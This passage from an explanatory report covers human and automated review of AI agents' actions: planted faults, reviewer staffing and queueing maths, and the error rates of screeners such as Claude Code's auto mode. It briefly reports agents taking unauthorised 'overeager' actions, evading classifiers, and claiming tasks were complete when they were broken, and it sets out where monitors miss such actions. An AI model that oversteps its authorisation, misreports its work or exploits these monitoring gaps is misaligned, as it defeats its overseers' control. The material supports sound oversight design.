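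The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both T and O, finding more planted Ts mostly made them better at finding Ts. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew their gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. A letting agency that planted only leaked bank details could end up with a reviewer who is good at spotting bank details but still misses wrong dates. The agency would need to vary the planted faults and add new kinds as the agent made new kinds of mistakes.

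Airports already do something similar. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, notifies the screener immediately if they find it, and keeps a score. US screeners whose monthly score falls too low must have more training. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each image.

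Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets made people quicker and more accurate at finding the rare ones, though prevalence still had more influence than reward.

Planting faults in a stream of text takes little work. If 10 of 10,000 messages are faults, the agency would have to add about 194 to raise the prevalence to 2%, and the reviewer would have roughly 2% more to read. The agency could also measure the reviewer's catch rate, which it can't do with so few real faults. If the true rate were 80%, the rate measured with 194 planted faults would usually be within about six percentage points of it. The measured rate would apply only to faults resembling the planted ones. The software must also delete any planted message that the reviewer misses, so that no tenant receives a made-up bank account number.

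### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far of people approving an agent's actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and the agent asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

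Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, or 13.6%. The other 910 approved it. Chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Testers who met the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. (Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.)

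Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, even though the catch rate fell steeply from 17% to 5%. If every tester had stayed as careful as those near the start, about 83% would still have approved the command. Perfectly scheduled breaks might therefore have raised the overall catch rate from 13.6% to roughly 17%. The fall may also have more than one cause, since Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. If some testers saw the command late because they had clicked through the earlier prompts quickly, they may have been less careful to begin with.

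Signal detection theory would help here if Anthropic had reported how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3%, the share of prompts that real users reject, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.8. They would barely have been able to tell a dangerous command from a routine one, and such reviewers need to understand commands better. If they refused only 0.1%, d′ would have been about 2.0. Much of the problem would then have been reluctance to refuse, which calls for giving reviewers permission to interrupt the work.

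### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The experiment makes that explanation much more plausible.

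The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and concerns work they care about. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject one only because they want a different design, whereas they would rarely have reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. If objectionable plans are common, the prevalence effect would also make users more likely to catch them. The gap is encouraging for reviewing plans, but it does not show that users would catch a dangerous step buried in one.

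Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules allowed almost any command. About 62% had either told the software not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. A dangerous command in such a session never reaches a reviewer, so the first step of a catch fails however attentive the reviewer is. Tired reviewers can evidently turn off the prompts if they control their own settings.

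### How far to trust the 13.6%

The code wasn't the testers' own, so they had little reason to protect it. Some may have recognised that the command was dangerous and decided that it didn't matter in a test environment. Developers protecting their own work would probably stop more dangerous commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they still approved the command.

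Each tester also saw only one fault, so none could learn from an earlier one. Jer Crane surely read his agent's commands differently after losing the PocketOS database. A reviewer who sees a real fault every week should do better than someone who has never seen one, and planted faults could provide that experience without real damage.

The prompts used default hold, so the testers could take as long as they wanted. Approving was still the quickest way to get on with their task, so the arrangement trained them to approve. Default release removes the habit of clicking "approve", but it also removes any need to look at the screen. The experiment didn't test default release, so either effect could be stronger.

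Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that its classifier would replace most of these prompts by default, and poor human performance made the classifier look better. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

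The result is strong evidence that people who are busy with something else review routine prompts poorly, but much weaker evidence about people whose job is to review.

### Reviewers whose only job is watching

Breast screening shows how reliably trained people can find rare faults. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers 360 specialists and mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Two specialists independently examined each woman's images. Their detection rate did not fall as they worked through up to 200 women's images after a break of 20 minutes or more. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years, so screening caught about 81% of the total. Some of the rest were probably not yet visible at screening.

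About 1% of these women had cancer, roughly the prevalence at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. The specialists had a second reader, set their own pace, and could keep looking at the images until they decided.

Someone who reviews an agent's messages from a queue could work under similar conditions, and if so, the vigilance decrement may be small. It is likely to be larger for someone listening to live speech, who hears the words only once and can't control their speed. More items per minute make detection worse and the decline steeper, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A message queue starts to resemble live speech when the delay is short and the agent writes faster than the reviewer can comfortably read.

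Rarity should affect both reviewers, since it affects radiologists and airport screeners. Training also matters. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that baggage screeners need it both before they start and at intervals afterwards to reach and keep a high detection rate. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who had practised a task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline during a watch. A reviewer can probably become that fluent at spotting swearwords or account numbers, but this is harder to imagine for wrong figures in emails, because every case is different.

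A full-time reviewer is at a disadvantage compared with Anthropic's testers or ordinary users, who know what they asked the agent to do. When the letting agency's agent cancels a plumber, the owner may remember telling it to, but a reviewer in another office sees only a polite, well-written cancellation. The reviewer may notice more than the owner but still judge the message less accurately, unless the screen also shows the instruction behind it.

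Sustained monitoring is also unpleasant. See describes it as mentally demanding and stressful, even when the signals are only pointers and lights. Content moderators must also cope with the abuse and violence they review, and a moderator who can't face another video has a strong motive to decide quickly. Breaks and rotation are therefore worth having for the reviewer's sake, regardless of their effect on the catch rate. Planting faults needs more thought in this kind of work, since every test would expose the moderator to more disturbing material.

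## How many reviewers a stream needs

Breaks, rotation and second observers all help reviewers catch faults, but they require paying more people. The rate at which items arrive and the time each one takes to review are enough to roughly estimate how many reviewers a stream needs, but this estimate is usually too low when items have a deadline.

### From items per minute to people employed

Suppose λ items arrive each minute and a reviewer needs s minutes for each, on average. The workload is

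a = λ × s

which is the number of reviewers the stream would keep busy without a pause. If eight messages arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, a is 4. (A fleet of 1,000 agents would produce such a stream if each wrote about one message every two hours.) The formula also works for a fixed pile of items. At 30 seconds each, all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's Codex snapshot would take 83 hours to review, while the 720 that reached outside the sandbox would take six.

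Nobody can work without a pause, and detection suffers when people try. The employer therefore divides the workload by the utilisation u, the share of the reviewers' available time that items take up:

reviewers on duty = λs / u

With u at 80%, an assumed figure, the eight messages a minute need 4 / 0.8 = 5 reviewers on duty. If the agents never stop, somebody has to fill those five seats for all 168 hours of the week:

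reviewers employed = reviewers on duty × 168 / h

Here h is the number of hours a week that one employee actually spends reviewing. We can estimate realistic values from the schedules of remote assistants, who advise driverless vehicles when the software requests help. Several companies described their assistants' hours to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, reports that the trucking company Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, described an easier schedule in its reply. Most of its assistants work from 9.45 a.m. to 6 p.m., with half an hour for lunch and a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work a day.

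Five such days come to about 34.6 hours. Staffing five seats around the clock would then take 5 × 168 / 34.6, or about 24 people, and 27 if holidays and illness use up another 10% of their time. So a workload that would keep four people fully occupied at all hours needs 27 on the payroll. If reviewers rested for ten minutes after every 30 minutes of review, as in one of the more successful vigilance experiments, the total would rise to about 32, unless they could do other useful work during those breaks.

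### Reading speed and output speed

A reviewer can't check an item much faster than they can read it. *How many words do we read per minute?* combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A 60-word email takes about 15 seconds at that speed. If the reviewer spends another 15 seconds comparing it with the tenant's request and deciding, the total is the half minute assumed above.

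Models write much faster than people read. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 tokens a second on its high setting. A token is a short piece of text, usually estimated at three-quarters of a word, so this is about 4,000 words a minute, enough to keep 17 people reading constantly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 67 tokens a second on its maximum setting, would need 13 readers. Celeris-1, the fastest model listed, produces 1,581 tokens a second and would need about 300.

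These speeds apply only while a model is writing, and many models reason for a while first. In the same measurements, Gemini 4 Carbon took about 152 seconds to begin its answer and less than six more to finish it. At 89 tokens a second, the answer was about 500 tokens long, or 375 words. Averaged over the whole 158 seconds, that is about 140 words a minute, which one reader could follow. GPT-6.1 Terra without reasoning took seven seconds to produce an answer of the same length, or about 3,300 words a minute. Someone reading only finished answers might therefore keep up with one agent that thinks for a long time, but not with one that replies immediately. If they also read the reasoning, the required reading speed would return to the higher figures.

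Reviewing also takes longer than reading, especially with code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents. Although 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58% felt the same about tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Developers also often met agents that reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken (41% of respondents). To find a missing part, a reviewer has to work out what the task required as well as read the output.

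Live speech has a simpler workload because each stream occupies one listener for as long as it lasts. *A Lingering Question Addressed* notes that people still understand recorded speech well at up to 275 words a minute. Faster playback can't get a reviewer ahead of a live speaker, but it can help them catch up after a lapse in attention, provided the delay is longer than the lapse. If the speaker talks at 150 words a minute (an assumed figure), a reviewer who missed ten seconds could listen at 275 and catch up in about 12 seconds.

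A synthetic newsreader that prepares its sentences in advance can supply a script for review. A reviewer can read a minute of speech in about 38 seconds, so two reviewers could just about cover three newsreaders, or one reviewer could cover a single newsreader with time to think. However, a reviewer who only reads the script wouldn't hear a mispronounced name.

### Why the queue fails before everyone is busy

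Five reviewers who take half a minute per item can review ten items a minute. If items arrived at even intervals and all took equally long, the team could handle nine a minute with a tenth of its time to spare. But if items arrive at random, even at an average of eight a minute, more than ten will arrive in about 18% of minutes. In some other minutes only four or five arrive, and some reviewers have nothing to do. They can't save that idle time for the next burst, so a queue forms even though the team has enough capacity on average.

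The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out the standard formula for such queues while studying telephone exchanges. For c reviewers with a workload of a, the probability that an arriving item finds everyone busy is

C = A / (A + S)

where A = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for k from 0 to c − 1. The probability that the item then waits longer than a time t for its review to start is

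P(wait > t) = C × e^(−(c − a)t / s)

with t and s in the same unit. For eight items a minute, c is 5 and a is 4, which makes A about 42.7 and S about 34.3. C is therefore 0.55, so more than half of the items have to wait. With t and s both at 30 seconds, the exponential is e^(−1), or 0.37, and 0.55 × 0.37 is about 20%.

| Items a minute | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait | Items waiting over 30 seconds |
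|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 4 s | 3% |
| 7 | 70% | 8 s | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 17 s | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 46 s | 46% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 105 s | 68% |
| 10 or more | 100% | keeps growing | eventually all |

With five reviewers, an increase from eight items a minute to nine more than doubles the share of items that wait over 30 seconds, to 46%. Adding a sixth reviewer would reduce that share to 9%.

The review also has to finish before the delay ends. With a one-minute delay, 29% of reviews would be unfinished at the deadline if eight items arrived per minute, and 49% if nine did. Slow reviews cause part of this. Under the formula's assumptions, 14% of reviews take more than a minute even if a reviewer opens the item immediately.

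Those assumptions are that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely (many short, a few very long), that reviewers take items in order, and that nothing leaves the queue unreviewed. Waits would be shorter if every review took exactly 30 seconds, but agents often produce items in batches, which makes waits longer. The letting agency's forty rent reminders, arriving within a second, would occupy all five reviewers for four minutes, so with a two-minute delay about half of them would reach the deadline unread. Demand also changes over the day. A team that copes with the daily average of eight items a minute may fall behind at nine every weekday morning, when tenants start writing. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says it tracks requests for help by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff.

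Larger teams can safely be busier, because random bursts partly cancel out. When every reviewer is busy 90% of the time, about 81% of items wait more than 30 seconds for a single reviewer, compared with 46% for a team of five and about 0.2% for a team of 50. A letting agency with one reviewer might therefore do better to share a team with other agencies. But a shared reviewer knows less about each agency's tenants and takes longer to understand each message, which raises s.

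Reviewers can also shorten the queue by hurrying. If five reviewers receiving nine items a minute cut their average review time from 30 seconds to 25, the share of items waiting more than 30 seconds falls from 46% to about 10%. But a 60-word email still takes 15 seconds to read, so the five seconds would come out of the time for checking and deciding. Reviewers would miss more problems, and a team measured only by its waiting times would still appear to have improved.

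### Default release hides the shortage

Under default hold, the formula describes the queue fairly well, because nothing leaves until a reviewer has dealt with it. If 12 items arrive each minute and the team can review 10, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 items are waiting and a new item waits 12 minutes.

Under default release, an item goes out if nobody has opened it when the delay ends. Each item that goes out unseen saves a reviewer half a minute and moves the items behind it forward, so the missed reviews keep the queue short. Suppose the five reviewers work under the same assumptions as before, but with default release, and that opening an item stops its clock so the reviewer can finish. A version of Erlang's model in which items leave at a deadline gives the following shares.

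| Items a minute | Released unseen, 30-second delay | Released unseen, two-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 8% | 1% |
| 12 | 21% | 17% |

The shares for eight and nine items a minute are much lower than the 20% and 46% in the earlier table, because every item that leaves makes room for others. They still limit the catch rate. If 8% of items go out unseen, and faults are as likely as other items to be among them, the probability p₁ that a fault reaches a reviewer in time is 92%. The catch rate may be lower than that, because reviewers may overlook some of the faults that reach them.

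The team can review at most ten items a minute. When an average of nine arrive each minute, a longer delay gives the team time to get through bursts, so almost none go out unseen. At 12 a minute, a longer delay helps little, because at least one item in six will go out unseen however long the delay is.

The software should prominently report how many items nobody opened, because this number shows a shortage of reviewers that other figures can hide. With a 30-second delay and 12 items a minute, for example, no item waits more than half a minute and the reviewers are busy about 95% of the time, so a manager who sees only those two figures might conclude that an understaffed team is efficient.

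### What Fox expected to pay

Broadcasters have less freedom to vary the size of a team, since somebody must listen to every minute of a live programme. In 2006 Fox, CBS, NBC Universal and NBC Telemundo gave the FCC a cost estimate by Andrew Setos, Fox's president of engineering. He had calculated the cost of delaying all the live news, sport and entertainment that Fox's 35 local stations produced, and he swore to the figures.

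The equipment would cost $3.5 million, or $100,000 a station, and would last about five years. Staff to operate and maintain it would cost about $16 million a year with two operating positions at each station, or $32 million with four, the number Fox used for its network programmes. That is about $457,000 or $914,000 per station each year. Spread over five years, the equipment adds $20,000 per station each year, so staff account for about 96% of the cost with two positions.

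These are 2006 dollars, from a company that was arguing against stricter regulation and had a reason to estimate high. Setos didn't explain how he arrived at the staff costs. They come to about $229,000 per position, which is presumably more than one salary because several people would share each position over a week. The broadcasters also pointed out that the median station in the smallest markets made about $225,000 a year before tax, so even one position at Fox's price would have wiped out its profit. (Fox's own stations were not typical of those markets, and a small station would probably have less live programming to cover.)

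The split between equipment and staff costs is more useful today than the totals. Storing text for two minutes costs almost nothing, so reviewers' wages would make up an even larger share of the cost for an agent that writes messages. But one team can review messages from many agents in turn, while local news stations need separate operators because they tend to broadcast their news at the same hours.

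### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists have approached staffing from the other side, by asking how many robots one person can operate. They call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

FO = (NT + IT) / IT

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT is the time a person needs to deal with it. (Olsen and Goodrich write IE, for interaction effort, because much of that time is thinking and hard to measure.) If an agent works for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of review, one person can supervise 10.5 / 0.5 = 21 of them. This is the workload formula again, since each agent takes up 1/21 of a person.

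If a new model does the same work five times as fast, the agent needs attention after two minutes and the fan-out falls to five. Anthropic measured a median turn of 45 seconds for Claude Code. With turns of that length and 30 seconds to look at each result, the formula gives a fan-out of 2.5, close to the three or four sessions that Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, keeps open.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. They used a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time. Groups of eight people competed for prize money, because earlier volunteers had often taken their pay without trying hard. With 18 robots available, people kept an average of 1.5 active if the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. In a maze with fewer obstacles,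 people kept an average of 9.1 planning robots active. A smaller screen reduced the average from 5.1 to 4.0, because people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

The number of active robots fell as their speed rose, as the formula predicts. When Olsen and Wood made the simplest robots three times as fast, the number fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one going all the time. They also suggested why real interaction times grow with the number of machines. Before solving a robot's problem, the operator has to choose which robot to help and recall what it was doing. A reviewer who moves between twenty agents' tasks must do the same.

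Researchers disagree about whether the formula gives a maximum. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* presents it as an upper bound for drones. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out, and that its size depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the person helps the robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) offer a newer model in *Fan-Out Revisited*, which they found more accurate than the usual ones.

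The fan-out is the number of agents that would keep one person busy all the time. For agents whose output has a deadline, it is safer to treat this number as an upper limit, because Erlang's formula shows that the queue grows long well before the reviewer is fully busy. While a robot that waits for help loses only time, an item that waits too long under default release is released without review.

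Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles, although some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, so Waymo had at most about 1.8 minutes of assistant time per ride.

This ratio would be far too optimistic for somebody who had to check everything an agent produced. Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars instead of watching them drive. They usually reply within seconds and then return to a shared pool. Waymo also told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. A reviewer has to find faults that the agent did not detect, and an agent that requests help only when it is unsure won't request it for those.

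Outsiders also can't calculate how busy the assistants are, because the arrival rate λ is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often assistants step in. The ratio also doesn't measure how accurate the assistants are. According to the same report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

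The companies have a safer answer to a long queue than default release. If nobody replies to an Aurora truck, it is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its reply that it acts earlier, by monitoring in real time how busy its assistants are. When they are stretched, it can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The owner of a fleet of agents could similarly pause some of them whenever the reviewers' utilisation passes a set limit, say 80%. The paused agents would finish their work later, but the items already in the queue would have a much better chance of reaching a reviewer before the deadline.

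## Automated screening ahead of the human reviewer

Pausing agents protects overloaded reviewers, but it also stops useful work. The owner can instead send reviewers fewer items by having a screener, an automated classifier, check everything first during the delay. The screener releases most items, blocks some, and passes the doubtful ones to a person.

Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who leaves agents running overnight, built a simple screener before Anthropic released its own. According to Vorwerck, the program sent each action to a small AI model before the agent carried it out. The model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent anything sensitive to Slack for a person to decide.

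### What a screener does with the delay

Reviewing eight messages a minute, at half a minute each, would take five reviewers on duty and about 27 on the payroll. If a screener released 90% of the messages, only 0.8 a minute would reach a person. One reviewer could handle that and be busy 40% of the time, and keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes five or six employees. But doubtful messages probably take longer to review. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take two reviewers on duty and about 11 employees.

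A screener also shortens the wait for most items. Suppose the screener takes two seconds to check a message, and the letting agency's delay is two minutes. Routine messages can go out after two seconds, and the reviewer still has 118 seconds to check a doubtful one. With so few messages waiting, it is also practical for the agency to use default hold for the doubtful ones, so that a message nobody has looked at is not sent.

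If the screener gives each item a risk score, the owner has to choose two thresholds. The screener sends items above the lower threshold to a person and blocks items above the higher one. Anthropic was cautious with the classifiers that detect hacking requests to its model Claude Fable 5.1, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in Claude Code that August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its classifier checks steps that go beyond reading and editing project files, using an AI model that was at first Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now usually Claude Sonnet 5.

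Anthropic first built the classifier with two stages. In the first, the model was asked whether to block the action and could answer only "yes" or "no", with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answered "yes", it examined the same material again and reasoned step by step before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

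A person could do the second stage's job, but the first stage would flag roughly 850 of 10,000 harmless calls, which would take about seven hours to review at 30 seconds each. The second stage would reduce these to about 40, or 20 minutes' work, but would let through about a tenth of the dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the results because they might contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

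When auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another way to do the task without involving a person, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Three blocks in a row are a much better reason to interrupt someone than a single block. If false stops occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three given actions in a row all being false stops would be about 1 in 16 million. The blocks therefore probably have a systematic cause. Either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which Anthropic considers the usual cause. At that rate, twenty false stops would take about 5,000 checked actions on average. The fallback's weak point is that approving the next action turns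 auto mode back on, so a user who approves by reflex cancels the fallback.

In March, Anthropic's system ended the run after repeated blocks if no user was present to ask. Under the current rules, the agent keeps working without the blocked action, which wastes less of an overnight run but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. This applies the default hold to the screener itself, so a breakdown shows up as stopped work rather than unchecked releases.

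Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier blocks matching actions. It looks for these limits in the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session, much as Summer Yue's instruction about her email apparently was. Condensing the session doesn't remove a rule in the settings file.

### Checking text while the model is writing it

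A separate check adds a round trip to a server before each action. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks actions as part of the request that produces them and returns the verdict with the model's response. Anthropic gives no figure for the time this saves.

A filter for ordinary text can start before the model has finished, by checking one piece at a time and releasing each piece that passes. If a piece has k tokens, the model writes v tokens a second and a check takes c seconds, the text reaches the reader after a delay of

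D = k / v + c

If the model writes 89 tokens a second and the filter takes 0.2 seconds (an assumed figure) to check each 50-token piece, the delay D is about 0.8 seconds. It stays the same however long the answer is, because the filter checks one piece while the model writes the next. Checking a 500-token answer only after it is complete would make the delay 5.8 seconds.

Speech gives the filter more time. A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, which this model writes in 0.3 seconds but a voice takes eight seconds to say. The filter could check the whole first sentence before the voice began, which would delay the start by half a second, and check each later sentence while the previous one played. A human reviewer needs more time than that, so a doubtful sentence would still cause a pause unless the voice was already several sentences behind the text.

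Smaller pieces shorten the delay but give the filter less text to check at a time. For example, "Please pay your rent into the following account" is harmless by itself, and the system may already have sent it before the wrong account number appears. A letting agency has little reason to accept this risk for email, because a tenant won't notice whether a message took one second or six.

### What the published error rates cover

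The 17% miss rate is Anthropic's most realistic figure because it comes from actions an agent really attempted. But it is based on about nine misses in only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

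Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the request left open which systems the agent could touch or how much damage it could risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's, because their tasks were unusually ambiguous. But the results do suggest that a screener's error rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what the agent may do.

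OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks actions that reach outside the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, it checked 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four, and the other three went to the user, so a person saw three items instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox. Some decisions also bypass the screener by design. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an agent's request to operate an app on the user's computer still goes straight to the user.

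| Published | Screener and test | Faults missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Auto mode, 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Auto mode, 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| March 2026 | Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| April 2026 | Auto mode, 160 checked actions on ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| April 2026 | Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
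| April 2026 | Auto-review, real actions that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| August 2026 | Auto mode, 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – |

The number of blocks in ordinary use doesn't show how good a screener is, because some blocks may be false stops. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-stop rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false stop even if the agent did nothing wrong. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were faults.

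### What a tired second reviewer adds

The 1,053 dangerous commands in the last row come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who stopped only 13.6% of them. Anthropic also reports how much the screener's catches overlapped with the testers', which shows how the two would perform together.

The classifier stopped 937 commands and missed 116. The testers had stopped only six of those 116, so 110 got past both. The testers had also stopped 137 of the 937 commands the classifier stopped.

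| Arrangement | Commands stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can stop a command | 943 | 89.6% |
| Only a command that both reject is stopped | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding the testers would therefore raise the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the combined rate would have been

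1 − (1 − 0.890) × (1 − 0.136) = 0.905

or about 90.5%. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands instead of six, and chance would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands it caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. So even with independent errors the second layer would have added little, and in practice it added less than half of that.

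In the last row, a person makes the final decision on everything the classifier flags. If testers had approved flagged commands as readily as ordinary ones, they would have released 800 of the 937. A prominent warning would surely have made them more careful, but nobody tested how much. An agent's owner should therefore let the screener block clear faults by itself rather than turn every block into another approval prompt.

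A specialist reviewer might add more than the testers did. Reviewing would be the specialist's main task rather than an interruption, with planned breaks and planted faults to maintain their detection rate. A specialist could also check information the classifier isn't given, such as the contents of a volume that an agent is about to delete. And since many of the classifier's misses concern consent, a specialist could ask the user. If we assume that specialists would catch half of the 116, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%. However, someone who catches 80% of all faults would probably catch a smaller share of those a screener missed, because those are likely to be harder to catch.

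### One real fault in 113 flags

When faults are rare, even an accurate screener produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one item in 10,000 is a fault, and the screener detects 89% of faults and flags 1% of acceptable items (the 1% is an assumed figure). Among a million items, it flags 89 of the 100 faults and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable items. About one in 113 of those 10,088 flags is a real fault.

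In general, the share of flags that are real is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the prevalence of faults, h is the share of faults that the screener flags and f is the share of acceptable items that it flags.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some support for a prevalence of one in 10,000. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer were equally rare, at least at the severity Anthropic counted. These figures cover only particular kinds of misbehaviour, and only the cases that monitoring detected. A letting agency would also count a wrong date as a fault, so the prevalence of faults in its output could easily be higher.

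| Faults among all items | Flags that are real, with 1% false alarms | Flags that are real, with 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |

At 30 seconds per item, the screener still cuts review time from 8,333 hours for a million items to 84 hours for the 10,088 it flags. Faults are also 88 times as common among the flags as in the original stream. But at 0.9%, they are still about as rare as the targets in the baggage-screening experiment in which people missed 30%. A reviewer who missed the same share would stop 62 of the 89 flagged faults and release the other 27, while giving nearly 10,000 acceptable items a chance to go out. That may be a good tradeoff for messages to tenants but a poor one for commands that delete databases.

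Reading the items the screener released would be a far worse use of the reviewer's time. Those 989,912 items contain 11 faults, or about one in 90,000, and would take roughly 8,250 hours to read.

The owner needs fewer planted faults after screening, because the reviewer sees fewer items. Adding about 1,020 to the flagged items would raise the share of real or planted faults among them to 10% and give the reviewer a tenth more to read. The owner would have to plant about 111,000 to reach 10% in the unscreened stream.

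### Which decisions to leave to people

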